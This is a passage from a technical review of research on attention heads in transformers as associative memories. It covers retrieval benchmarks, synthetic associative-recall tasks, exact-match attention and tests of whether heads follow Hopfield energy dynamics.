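Over long distances, then, these models retrieve passages much more reliably by matching words than by matching meaning. This doesn't rule out the Hopfield account, even though an associative memory is supposed to recover an item from an imperfect cue. In Ramsauer and colleagues' error bound, the error grows when a poor cue reduces the effective separation between patterns, and it also grows with the number of stored patterns. A cue that works in a small memory can therefore fail in a large one.

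### Evidence that heads also match meanings

Other models show a similar decline on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share almost no words with the hidden sentence. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%.

But the heads that Ma and colleagues selected don't match only identical words. On NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.9 when it read the 2,048 tokens these heads chose, 15.5 when it read the whole text, and 0.3 when it read 2,048 tokens chosen by BM25, a keyword search method. The heads must therefore respond to some similarity in meaning. At 128,000 tokens, the score with their selection was only 5.5.

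Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, argue that the original retrieval score misses heads of this kind because it requires the attended token and the generated token to be the same. A head might read "Eiffel Tower" and return "Yuki", the name of the person linked with it. They instead measured how much a head's output from each position raises the score of the correct answer:

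φ = α · uᵀ W_O v

Here α is the attention weight on the position, v is the value at that position, and u is the direction that raises the answer's score. A head ranks highly if these contributions are larger in the hidden sentence than elsewhere.

One test of the heads replaces each head's query with its average, which disrupts the matching but leaves the stored keys and values intact. In Qwen3-8B, doing this to the top 50 heads lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Doing it to 50 heads chosen by the original retrieval score lowered the overlap to 0.292. Simple arithmetic and recall of facts stored in the weights were unaffected.

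This is good evidence that the answers depend on what these heads look for. But it doesn't conflict with Oskin's results, because the texts were only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and Oskin's models also answered many questions by description at those lengths.

Results from newer models are the strongest reason not to generalise from Oskin's results. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on texts of up to a million characters, about 200,000 tokens. One question was who couldn't eat brandade, a fish dish, when the only clue in the text was that Stuart was vegan. In a version that added a second sentence with the connecting fact, Gemini 3 Flash cited each of the two sentences more than 99% of the time, GPT-5 at least 95%, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B less than 30%.

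The added sentence makes this test easier than Oskin's, because it can give the model a word to search for. The stronger models might also write out the missing link before they answer, as Oskin's models did when prompted. Banerjee and colleagues measured answers and citations but not attention, so their results don't show whether heads in these models match distant passages by meaning or whether the models first put the question into words the passage uses.

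## Training models on artificial recall tasks

In an associative recall task, researchers generate the key-value pairs themselves, so they know which tokens a head should read, whereas in ordinary text they can only guess. They draw new random pairs for every sequence so that a model can't store the answers in its weights. They can also vary the number of pairs, the amount of irrelevant text, or the model's width and depth.

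The most widely used version, multi-query associative recall, comes from Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*. Their example lists five pairs and then asks about each of them:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, then A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Whenever a token repeats, the model has to output the token that followed it earlier, which is what an induction head does.

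Even a simple task like this can have shortcuts. Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Direct access attention*, point out that if every key comes up exactly once in the questions, a model can rule out answers without looking anything up. With eight pairs, elimination alone gives an accuracy of 0.34. They therefore let questions repeat and hid the earlier answers so that the model couldn't copy them.

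### Attention and models with a fixed-size memory

Arora and colleagues designed the task to explain why gated convolutions predicted text slightly worse than transformers, even though earlier studies had found that they could solve recall tasks perfectly. Gated convolutions need less computation than transformers and combine tokens using filters that stay the same for every text. The comparison used 17 language models that the team had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

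To find where the gap arose, Arora and colleagues picked out tokens that completed a two-token phrase that had appeared earlier in the same text and was rare in the training data. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the gap on average. Among the models with about 125 to 360 million parameters, that share of the gap ranged from 40% for a plain convolution to 100% for two of the gated models. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a gated convolution 20 times its size.

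The earlier recall tasks were too easy because they had only one question per sequence and fewer than 50 different tokens. Two-layer transformers with a width of 64 also solved a harder version, with many questions per sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions reached 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. Their fixed filters combine tokens at set distances, but the distance from a question to its matching key varies between sequences.

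Dennis and colleagues varied the number of key-value pairs given to one-layer models. They compared softmax attention with linear attention and a state-space model, which updates a fixed-size memory as it processes the input. Linear attention stores every pair in a single matrix. This matrix is a sum of outer products, like the matrices in an induction circuit, but the model builds it from the keys and values in the context.

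| Pairs | Softmax attention | Linear attention | State-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 1.000 | chance |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.993 | chance |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.652 | chance |
| 512 | 1.000 | 0.340 | chance |

Chance accuracy is 0.002. The linear model has an estimated capacity of 264 pairs, but it writes to its memory at every token, not only at the pairs. It makes 208 writes in the 64-pair task and 336 in the 128-pair task, where its accuracy starts to fall. Softmax attention avoids this limit because it stores every key and value separately. In a similar test, *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that softmax attention was at least 99.9% accurate in every setting, while gated linear attention needed a larger memory as the number of pairs grew.

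### Failures that come from training

A model can fail a recall task because it can't represent the solution or because training didn't find it. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) examined this question in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, using more than 3,000 training runs. Attention succeeded across a wide range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Hyena, a gated convolution, and Mamba, a state-space model, scored near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfectly at a few. Arora and colleagues had tried four learning rates, so they could have missed the ones that work.

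With a finer search, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width. Hyena improved too, but narrow versions still did much worse than attention. Poor training therefore explains only part of the gap that earlier studies reported. It may also have affected the state-space results of Dennis and colleagues, who trained every model at one learning rate with one random seed. Their linear attention result is more reliable because its accuracy fell close to the predicted capacity.

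Softmax attention can also fail to learn the task. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, found that small two-layer transformers hadn't learned to recall even four pairs after 100,000 steps. They succeeded when training began with two pairs and the number doubled in stages. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) reports that accuracy on this task stays low for much of training and then rises quickly. The paper therefore doesn't treat a low score after a fixed amount of training as evidence of what a model can represent.

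One-layer transformers fail for a different reason. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that widening them up to 2,048 dimensions didn't help. In one comparison, accuracy was 2%, against 99% for a one-layer Mamba. But the one-layer transformer also reached 99% when a short convolution mixed neighbouring tokens before the head computed its queries, keys and values. Applying the convolution only to the keys or only to the values worked equally well. The convolution plays the same role as the previous-token head in an induction circuit. The one-layer models of Dennis and colleagues succeeded for the same reason, since each position received the embeddings of two consecutive tokens.

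The loss of the failing one-layer transformers still changed abruptly during training. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that these models were trying to form induction heads. A simpler possibility is that they had learned to guess among the values in the sequence. They recalled about one pair per sequence on average, however many pairs it contained, and random guessing among those values would give the same result.

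High accuracy on a recall task doesn't show which mechanism a model uses. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) used causal interventions to compare models that had learned to recall. Transformers stored each association in the context by induction, before the question appeared. Mamba was nearly as accurate but seemed to compute the association only at the last position, using a single layer.

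### Overlapping embeddings

The keys in these tasks are distinct tokens, but their vectors overlap when a model has more tokens than dimensions. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) calculated when this overlap prevents a model from learning to recall.

One artificial recall task requires a model to find a token in its context and recall an associated token from its weights. Each sequence contains L tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of V. A trigger vector marks one of them, and the correct answer is that token's partner under a fixed one-to-one mapping. A single head has to find the marked token, and the rest of the model has to learn the mapping from N training sequences. The embeddings are random vectors in d dimensions. With d = 100, the dot product of two embeddings of length one typically has a magnitude of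 about 0.1 and can be positive or negative.

For a model without a feed-forward layer, accuracy approaches 100% as the vocabulary grows if

d² ≳ V and d² ≳ V^(2/3) L^(8/3) / N^(4/3)

where ≳ means "at least, ignoring constants and powers of log V". The first condition gives the weights room for V associations. The second lets the head pick out the trigger from the noise that the other tokens add during training. The result rests on several assumptions:

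- The sequence length is a power of V between 0 and 1, so texts are shorter than the vocabulary.
- N is at least of order V log V, so that training covers every token, and much smaller than VL.
- All the embeddings, including the trigger, are independent Gaussian vectors.
- Training consists of three gradient steps. The first changes the value matrix by a small amount, the second makes a large change to the matrix that sets the attention scores, and the third makes a large change to the value matrix.

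More data can make up for fewer dimensions. If V is 10,000 and N is 100,000, and we ignore constants and logarithms, 100 dimensions are enough for sequences of up to about 1,000 tokens. With 5,000 tokens, the model needs about 855 dimensions, or 184 if it sees ten times as many examples.

Adding a feed-forward layer of width m replaces the first condition with md ≳ V, so a wider layer can make up for smaller embeddings. The layer's input weights are random and fixed, and its activation function must be a polynomial φ for which φ(0), φ′(0) and φ″(0) are all nonzero. The embeddings also need d ≳ V^(1/(k+1)), where k is the degree of the lowest non-constant term in the function's Hermite expansion. When m is much smaller than both d²L and dV, the search succeeds if

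d√m ≳ V L² / N

In wider layers, other sources of noise set the limit.

Vural and colleagues tested these predictions by training models of many sizes. In models without a feed-forward layer, with sequences about as long as the vocabulary, the required d² grew as V^2.02, close to the predicted V^2. Increasing the number of examples from about V log V to V^1.5 lowered the exponent to 1.42, compared with a prediction of about 1.32. However, they measured these exponents at 10 to 15% accuracy, while the theorem concerns accuracy close to 100%.

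Longer training weakened the effect. After 16 passes through the data with a standard optimiser, the required size was close to the minimum needed for storage. Vural and colleagues also prove that any method using only noisy versions of certain averages from the untrained head fails if N is below about the smaller of V and VL/d². Part of the trade-off between data and dimensions therefore comes from the information available early in training. The difficulty is in finding the marked token, because the mapping is easy to learn once the head has found it. But the trigger gives every marked token the same feature, so the head never has to match one token's identity with another's.

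### Heads that can only match exactly

Another way to study lookup is to build a head that can only do lookup. In latest exact match attention, every entry of a query or key is either +1 or −1. The head returns the value at the most recent earlier position whose key equals the query in every entry, so it can't average values. If no earlier key matches, it returns zero and therefore doesn't need an attention sink.

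This rule is hard to train because a small change in the weights usually changes no match, which leaves training without a signal. Brösamle solved this in two parts. To make the entries binary, the model uses their signs when it computes its output, but training treats the sign function as a smooth curve when it works out how to change the weights. To find the latest match, the model starts with a softer rule. Going back from the newest key to the oldest, each key takes a fraction

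σ(α(q · k − c))

of the weight that newer keys have left over. With 64 entries, an exact match scores 64 and a key with one wrong entry scores 62. During training, c rises from 0 to 63, which puts the threshold between these two scores. Then α rises from 0.125 to 10, so that an exact match takes over 99.99% of the remaining weight and any other key takes less than 0.01%. When Brösamle trained a language model with the exact rule from the beginning, no query ever found a match.

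The recall models had two layers with one head each. They trained only on sequences with eight pairs, yet in all three runs they answered 99.6 to 99.7% of questions correctly on sequences with 4,096 pairs. But with a different learning-rate schedule, one of the three runs failed almost completely. Ordinary transformers also solved the task at 4,096 pairs, but they had trained on sequences of that length.

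Three models that kept the soft rule and ordinary keys also learned from eight pairs but failed on long sequences, with accuracies of 0%, 23% and 9% at 4,096 pairs. They failed because of leakage, in which each non-matching key takes a little weight before the head reaches the right one. If 1,000 newer keys each take 0.1% of what remains, only 37% is left for the match. When Brösamle set every fraction below 0.1 to zero, without retraining, all three models scored above 90%, so they had already learned to find the right key.

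Each exact-match head attends to at most one token, so its mechanism is easy to follow. The models had learned an induction circuit. In the first layer, over 99.5% of the value tokens attended to the key just before them. In the second layer, the queries attended to the right value in 99.4 to 99.8% of cases, almost exactly the models' accuracy.

The softmax models had learned the same circuit but spread their attention more widely. The table shows the average share of attention that went to the correct token with 4,096 pairs.

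| Softmax model | First layer: the preceding key | Second layer: the paired value |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 51% | 93% |
| Run 2 | 59% | 84% |
| Run 3 | 100% | 69% |

All three models answered almost perfectly. A head can therefore look up a token successfully with only 69% of its attention on the right one, as long as no other token gets much. If the remaining 31% were spread evenly, this head would fall in class I under the count that Ramsauer and colleagues applied to BERT.

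The two kinds of model differ more when several keys match. Brösamle paired each of 64 keys with four values in turn, a pattern none of the models had seen in training. The exact-match models gave 99.6% of their probability to the latest value. The softmax models gave it 53% on average and spread the rest over the earlier values and unrelated tokens.

Dennis and colleagues built another kind of exact lookup, in which the signs of a key's 12 entries determine which of 4,096 cells it belongs to, and a query returns the average of the values in its cell. These models also made no errors with up to 512 pairs. With 128 pairs, a trained model used only 59 cells per head, so many pairs shared a cell. A head in such a model therefore often returns an average of several values, and the model can find the correct answer only by combining its 22 heads.

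### Exact matching in language models

Brösamle also trained language models with 29 to 834 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The table compares their loss, in nats, with that of softmax transformers and of gated DeltaNet, a model with a fixed-size memory.

| Approximate parameters | Softmax | Exact match | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 million | 3.751 | 4.345 | 3.664 |
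| 77 million | 3.256 | 3.545 | 3.200 |
| 309 million | 2.759 | 2.945 | 2.735 |
| 834 million | 2.506 | 2.657 | 2.492 |

At 77 million parameters and above, an exact-match model did about as well as a softmax transformer with 55 to 57% as many parameters. The gap in loss narrowed from 0.59 nats in the smallest models to 0.15 in the largest. So a language model can do reasonably well even when each head reads at most one token.

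It isn't clear how much of the remaining gap comes from the rule and how much from the difficulty of training it. At 77 million parameters, a model with the soft rule and ordinary keys had a loss of 3.189, slightly better than softmax, so favouring recent matches isn't the problem. In the largest exact-match model, 56 of the 576 heads never found a match, which suggests that better training would help.

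The exact-match models recalled distant text better than gated DeltaNet but worse than softmax. One test used rare two-word phrases that had last occurred 8,000 to 16,000 tokens earlier. Replacing the earlier occurrences with random tokens raised the exact-match model's loss on the repeated word by 2.1 nats and gated DeltaNet's by 0.7. In another test, the models had to find a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of filler. Softmax found it every time, exact match 91% of the time and gated DeltaNet 39%.

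The filler repeated the same few sentences, which made this test unusually easy for exact matching. After at most 24 repetitions, new copies only overwrote identical entries, so lengthening the text didn't add entries for the heads to search. On harder versions of the test, the exact-match model rarely produced the answer.

Requiring every head to use exact-match lookup doesn't make every head search for a specific item. In the recall models, all the key tokens produced the same code in the first layer, so each value token read the most recent key token. In the largest language model, the average head had stored only about 1,750 different keys after 16,384 tokens, so many tokens shared a key and later ones overwrote earlier ones. Most heads read mainly from nearby tokens.

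### From artificial tasks to ordinary text

Success on these tasks shows that attention can learn lookup, but not that heads trained on text mostly do it. A recall task rewards only finding the right value, while a model trained on ordinary text can also lower its loss by learning grammar, tracking the topic or memorising common phrases.

The best evidence that findings from artificial recall tasks carry over to language modeling comes from experiments that add a little attention to a model without any. Arora and colleagues added attention in three layers of a gated convolution model with about 360 million parameters, then measured perplexity on repeated rare phrases.

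| Tokens that could use attention | Perplexity on repeated rare phrases |
|---|---|
| None | 5.98 |
| Randomly chosen tokens | 6.17 |
| Tokens that had occurred earlier in the text | 2.35 |
| All tokens, in an ordinary transformer | 1.98 |

Attention helped when the model could use it at repeated tokens, as expected if its main advantage over convolutions is lookup. *Memory by Design* (2026) later found that attention still had the highest accuracy on similar phrases in Wikipedia articles, ahead of several newer designs with a fixed-size memory.

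The same results suggest that most predictions don't depend on this kind of lookup. Transformers also use their heads on the other 93.6% of tokens, but the best gated convolutions, which have fixed filters, predicted those tokens almost as well. The measure misses some lookups because it counts only repeated pairs of tokens, not matches between synonyms.

A model can get better at predicting text while getting worse at recall. When Brösamle trained the 77-million-parameter exact-match model on five times as much text, its loss fell from 3.545 to 3.452, but its recall of rare phrases got worse at every distance. The softmax model improved on both.

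Ordinary text is also less orderly than a list of pairs. In 72% of cases where a rare phrase recurred after 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, its first word had appeared in between with a different continuation. A head that returns the latest match would give the wrong word in those cases, so a model has to use more of the context to choose among the matches.

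## Whether heads follow the dynamics of a Hopfield network

The strongest form of the Hopfield claim is that attention moves a token's state downhill on an energy surface, and that repeating the update would bring the state to rest at a stored pattern. A head could pass every lookup test described so far without behaving this way, because those tests cover only what a head finds and returns in a single step.

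### What the convergence proof requires

The Hopfield energy is the sum of a logarithmic term, which curves downwards, and a quadratic term, which curves upwards. Ramsauer and colleagues prove convergence with a standard method for sums of this kind. The method replaces the logarithmic term with its tangent plane at the current state. This plane never lies below the logarithmic term, and the plane plus the quadratic term is lowest at X softmax(βXᵀξ), so moving there can't raise the energy. Successive states also get closer together.

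This argument works only if the output is an average of the same vectors that the head compares with the query. Suppose a head has the keys +1 and −1 but returns −1 when it matches the first and +1 when it matches the second. With β = 2, repeating the update eventually makes the state alternate between about 0.96 and −0.96. Every step is a correct lookup, but no energy can fall at every step because the state keeps returning to the same two values.

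A trained head has separate value and output matrices, but its output could still happen to point downhill. For a token with residual vector x that attends to tokens y₁ to y_N, the natural energy is

−√d_k log Σⱼ exp(xᵀ W_QᵀW_K yⱼ / √d_k)

If the other tokens stay fixed, the downhill direction of the energy is W_QᵀW_K times the attention-weighted average of the yⱼ. The head adds W_O W_V times the same average. The two directions agree in every context only if the output-value circuit is a multiple of the query-key circuit. In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) show that using the key matrix as the value matrix and the transposed query matrix as the output matrix guarantees this. Standard transformers learn all four matrices separately.

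The idealised induction head violates this condition because it needs different matrices for its query-key and output-value circuits. Its query-key circuit matches the current token, A, with the mark "preceded by A". If its output-value circuit used the same matrix, the head would read that mark and write A again instead of the next token, B. Lowering the Hopfield energy strengthens the match but doesn't retrieve B.

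The residual connection causes a further mismatch. A downhill step of size η on the Hopfield energy gives

(1 − η) ξ + η X softmax(βXᵀξ)

so the more the network moves towards the patterns, the more of the old state it gives up. A transformer keeps the whole old state and adds the head's output. Xu and colleagues account for this by leaving out the quadratic term. The residual update is then an exact downhill step for a head with tied matrices, but the energy can keep falling as the state grows longer, so there is no stored pattern at which to settle unless something else limits the state's length.

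Even a head that met all these conditions would take only one step of the Hopfield dynamics. The next layer has different weights and therefore a different energy, and the other tokens have also changed by then. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* says that a transformer does not usually "iterate one symmetric energy to equilibrium". Rotary position encoding is a further difficulty because it makes the effective weights depend on the positions of both tokens. Xu and colleagues avoided rotary encoding and represented position by adjusting the attention scores instead.

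### Symmetry in trained heads

An energy for all the tokens together has stricter requirements, because each token is both a query and a key. According to *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025), existing accounts of this kind assume symmetric weight matrices, a single head and infinitesimally small steps. The paper relaxes the first two assumptions. It allows an asymmetric query-key product under certain conditions on the starting vectors, but the value matrix should still be symmetric.

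Trained query-key circuits tend to be more symmetric than random matrices. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) measures the symmetric share of each head's circuit on a scale where 1 means that any two tokens score each other equally and 0 means that swapping them reverses the sign of the score. Random matrices score just over 0.5. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of heads scored above this, and some were almost entirely symmetric.

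However, scoring above 0.5 is a much weaker condition than being symmetric. The symmetric parts also had negative eigenvalues, roughly proportional in size to the positive ones. In a direction with a negative eigenvalue, tokens that share a feature lower each other's scores, which is the opposite of how a memory matches a damaged pattern to the stored original.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) found more symmetry in the query-key circuits of models like BERT, which read in both directions, than in those of models that generate text. The assumption of symmetry is therefore less accurate for text-generating models, the kind most studies of lookup have examined. Even a symmetric query-key circuit wouldn't be enough to make a head follow Hopfield dynamics, because the head's output also depends on its value and output matrices.

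### The retrieval-error bound in numbers

Ramsauer and colleagues' error bound says how well separated the stored patterns must be for one update to recover a pattern. Consider a head that works in 64 dimensions, so that β = 1/8, and reads 512 tokens. Suppose the error should be less than a tenth of the length of the longest key. If the query equals the stored pattern and the nearby fixed point does too, the bound guarantees this when

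2 × 511 × exp(−Δ/8) < 0.1

which requires a separation Δ of about 74, or 9.2 after scaling. For comparison, a lead of 8.4 gives the best key 90% of the weight.

Whether keys can be this far apart depends on their lengths and directions. A key whose components have variance 1 has a length of about 8, so its dot product with itself is about 64. Even if it were perpendicular to every other key, its separation would be only about 64, short of 74. If 512 such keys pointed in random directions, the largest dot product between a given key and any other would typically be about 24, leaving a separation of about 40. Keys in random directions would need a length of about 11 to reach a separation of 74.

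The required separation is even larger when the query doesn't match its pattern exactly. With keys of length 11, a query that differs from its pattern by a tenth of that length raises it by about 24, to 98.

A head that fails to meet the bound may still retrieve, because the bound is only a guarantee and a head can do better than the guaranteed level. The bound also assumes that the query lies close to a key, which attention doesn't require. Doubling the length of a query that equals the right key doubles every score and sharpens the match. By the bound's measure, though, the longer query is a very poor cue, because its distance from the key equals the key's length.

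*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) is the closest thing to a large survey of key geometry. It examines 5,888 sets of keys in 16 language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, using texts of up to 1,024 tokens. For each set, Lee divided the largest squared key length by the average squared key length. The ratio averaged 1.5, so the longest key was typically only about 22% longer than the root-mean-square length.

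Keys of similar length fit the Hopfield theory, whose capacity theorem assumes patterns of equal length. But randomly initialised models also had length ratios of about 1.5, so training doesn't produce this similarity. The ratio also doesn't measure differences in direction. If all 512 keys were identical, the ratio would be 1 and the separation would be zero.

Lee also subtracted the average score from each query's scores and called the result an "energy field", although it isn't the Hopfield energy. In one head of a LLaMA model reading 256 tokens of Dickens, the first token scored 6.1 above the average and the current token 1.5 above it. For 256 tokens, the bound would require a scaled separation of 8.5. A key's lead over the highest-scoring other key can't exceed its lead over the average of the others, so even the first token, this head's attention sink, had a typical lead of less than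 8.5.

This comparison is rough because the theorem concerns the separation between keys, while Lee's figures describe the scores between queries and keys. Lee's figures also come from a single head. A proper check would compute the dot products among each head's keys and compare them with the bound for the same text. It would also measure the distance between each query and the key it matches.

### Why one step can be better than many

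The best evidence for an energy step comes from a task designed to suit it. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta gave an attention layer a set of example vectors and a noisy vector from the same source, and trained it to estimate the clean version. Training led to weights close to multiples of the identity matrix. The layer therefore compares vectors directly and returns an average of the vectors that it compared, multiplied by some number α. With s as the state and x₁ to x_N as the examples, this is one downhill step of size α on the energy

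(1/2α) sᵀs − (1/β) log Σₜ exp(β xₜᵀs)

The examples in the prompt are the stored patterns, so the energy surface changes with each prompt.

Training produced matching query-key and output-value circuits, which the architecture did not require. The layer also reached the best possible accuracy on some of the tasks. The model takes only one step because it has only one layer, so the number of steps is not a result of training.

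Running more Hopfield updates can make the estimate worse, because the best estimate of a noisy vector is usually a blend of the possible clean vectors. Suppose the clean value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the observation y includes Gaussian noise with variance σ². The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is tanh(y/σ²). A Hopfield network that stores +1 and −1 and has β = 1/σ² gives this estimate after one update.

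| Noise variance | Observation | After one update | Expected squared error | After many updates | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the observation barely favours +1. One update gives an estimate that reflects this uncertainty, but repeating the update treats the estimate as new evidence and ends close to +1. In the bottom row, the noise is so strong that the energy has only one minimum, halfway between the patterns. Repeated updates end there from every observation, so the final answer doesn't depend on the query. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta saw the same problem when they repeated the update.

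These results support the view that attention can be a step on a Hopfield-type energy, but not that its purpose is to reach a stored pattern. In the task studied, the layer can also return an average of what it matched, whereas an induction head has to return a different item from the one it matched.

### Repeating the update

Repeating the update should help when the goal is to recover one stored item exactly. In *Associative Retrieval as Test-Time Optimization in Transformer Attention*, a small 2026 workshop study that they call preliminary, Roy and Roy applied attention repeatedly to artificial Gaussian vectors and to vectors representing images of handwritten digits. Recall from partial or noisy cues improved by 13 to 16%, and the states converged stably. This doesn't contradict the denoising results, because the best answer differs between the two tasks. When the state starts at 0.1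 in the example above, many updates work better if only +1 or −1 counts as correct, but a single update is better for reducing squared error.

Neither experiment iterated the update of a head from a pretrained language model. This would require choosing how to turn the head's output back into a query, and different choices would define different dynamics. For example, one could send the output through W_O and W_Q, with or without adding the old residual vector, or ignore the value matrix and average the keys instead. Convergence under one choice wouldn't show that the model itself uses those dynamics.

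Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by building the repetition into the model. They trained language models on the scale of 100 million parameters with the tied matrices described above, which roughly halve the attention parameters. With one step per layer, perplexity was only slightly worse than in comparable Llama models. A second step consistently improved the tied attention layers, and some versions did better than the Llama models despite having fewer parameters. Applying an ordinary layer twice brought little or no improvement, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

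Three or more steps gave no consistent benefit, although up to eight helped on an artificial problem. Xu and colleagues suspect that longer chains of updates are hard to train. Another possible reason, suggested by the denoising example, is that settling completely discards information the next layer needs. Xu and colleagues' results show that language models can work well when their heads take energy steps. Since they had to impose the ties, the results don't show that ordinary training produces them.

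*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* also changes the architecture to fit the theory. A modern Hopfield network's update matches attention only if its hidden units adjust instantly. Masumura and Taki dropped that assumption and kept the hidden state, so that attention scores carry over from one layer to the next. This improved the accuracy of image and GPT models without adding parameters, and it kept the tokens' vectors from becoming too similar. The improvement shows that the theory is useful for designing models, but it is weak evidence that ordinary heads follow Hopfield dynamics, because they lack the added state.

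### Energy measurements in pretrained models

Measuring an energy from layer to layer tests the dynamics of existing models more directly. *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?*, the opening post of a series of experiments, tests a theory by Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet. Their idealised transformer rescales every token's vector to length 1 and replaces the query, key and value matrices with the identity. Tokens then attract one another, quickly form clusters, and slowly merge into a single point. As they do so, the quantity

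E = (1/(2βn²)) Σᵢⱼ exp(β xᵢᵀxⱼ)

has to rise at every step, where n is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all pairs. The theory calls this an energy, but with the opposite sign convention from Hopfield's, so here tokens move uphill.

The tests covered four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and two sizes of ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer. Clusters formed in all seven models and persisted over several layers. The energy rose overall between the first layer and the last, but it fell at one or more layers in every model, for every prompt and at all four values of β, from 0.1 to 5.

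ALBERT is the most informative case because applying its layer repeatedly comes closest to repeating a Hopfield update. After about 24 repetitions, the tokens in ALBERT-base had nearly merged into one point. In a Hopfield network, that would correspond to the fixed point that averages all the patterns rather than to recall of a single pattern. In ALBERT-xlarge, however, fewer than 30% of token pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 after 48 repetitions.

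A fall in E means that some tokens moved apart, which pure attraction can't cause. The post suggests that the value matrices may be the cause, since negative eigenvalues can turn attraction into repulsion. But each measurement compares the residual stream before and after a whole layer, so the feed-forward block could also have pushed the tokens apart. Measuring the energy between the attention and feed-forward blocks would separate their effects.

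More importantly, E covers all pairs of tokens in the residual stream and ignores the head's own queries and keys, so it isn't the head's Hopfield energy. A Hopfield network can lower E by recalling a pattern correctly. Suppose patterns A and B have length 1 and are at right angles, and a state of length 1 lies between them, 40 degrees from A. With a Hopfield β of 20, the network recalls A and its Hopfield energy falls, as it should. The state has moved closer to A but away from B. Treating the three vectors as tokens and computing E with β = 0.1 gives a drop of just under 1%, well over the post's 0.1% threshold for a violation. With β = 2, E rises.

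The result is therefore good evidence that the idealised clustering theory does not describe trained transformers exactly, but only indirect evidence about whether heads follow Hopfield dynamics. Some of it is also provisional. The post describes plans to repeat the measurements with corrected code, though it says the falls in energy are expected to remain. It reports no clustering in an untrained ALBERT but lists that control among the results still to be settled.

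### A head selected from 144

If researchers search enough heads, they can find a convincing-looking correlation between a physical theory and a model's output. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) treated tokens in GPT-2 small as interacting magnetic spins. They wrote 20 factual prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer. For each of the model's 144 heads, they used the theory to calculate how strongly it should favour the right answer, then compared this with the whole model's preference. The best head, in layer 3, had a correlation of about −0.70 across the prompts (reported p < 0.001).

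That p-value applies to a head chosen in advance. With 20 prompts, an unrelated head would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 0.06 to 0.07% of the time. If 144 unrelated heads varied independently, at least one would reach that level in roughly one search out of ten. Keeping the risk of any false positive at 5% would require a correlation of about 0.72. Heads in the same model aren't independent, so the exact risk is uncertain, but accounting for the search removes most of the apparent significance. It would have been fairer to choose the head on ten prompts and test it on the other ten.

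The ablation doesn't strengthen the result. On one prompt, the model favored the wrong answer, with a logit difference of −0.85. Removing the selected head changed the difference to −0.88, while removing a control head with a low correlation changed it to −1.72. Bhattacharjee and Lee nevertheless write in their abstract that the ablations confirm a causal link. The negative correlation also means the selected head's calculated preference tended to oppose the model's.

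Even a strong correlation on new prompts would have been little evidence about whether heads lower an energy. Bhattacharjee and Lee computed each head's preference with the ordinary attention formula, including the value and output matrices, and compared the result with the two answers' embeddings. This calculation does not move a state to lower energy or repeat an update. They also used the embeddings of the prompt's words as the input, whereas a head in layer 3 receives vectors that earlier layers have changed.
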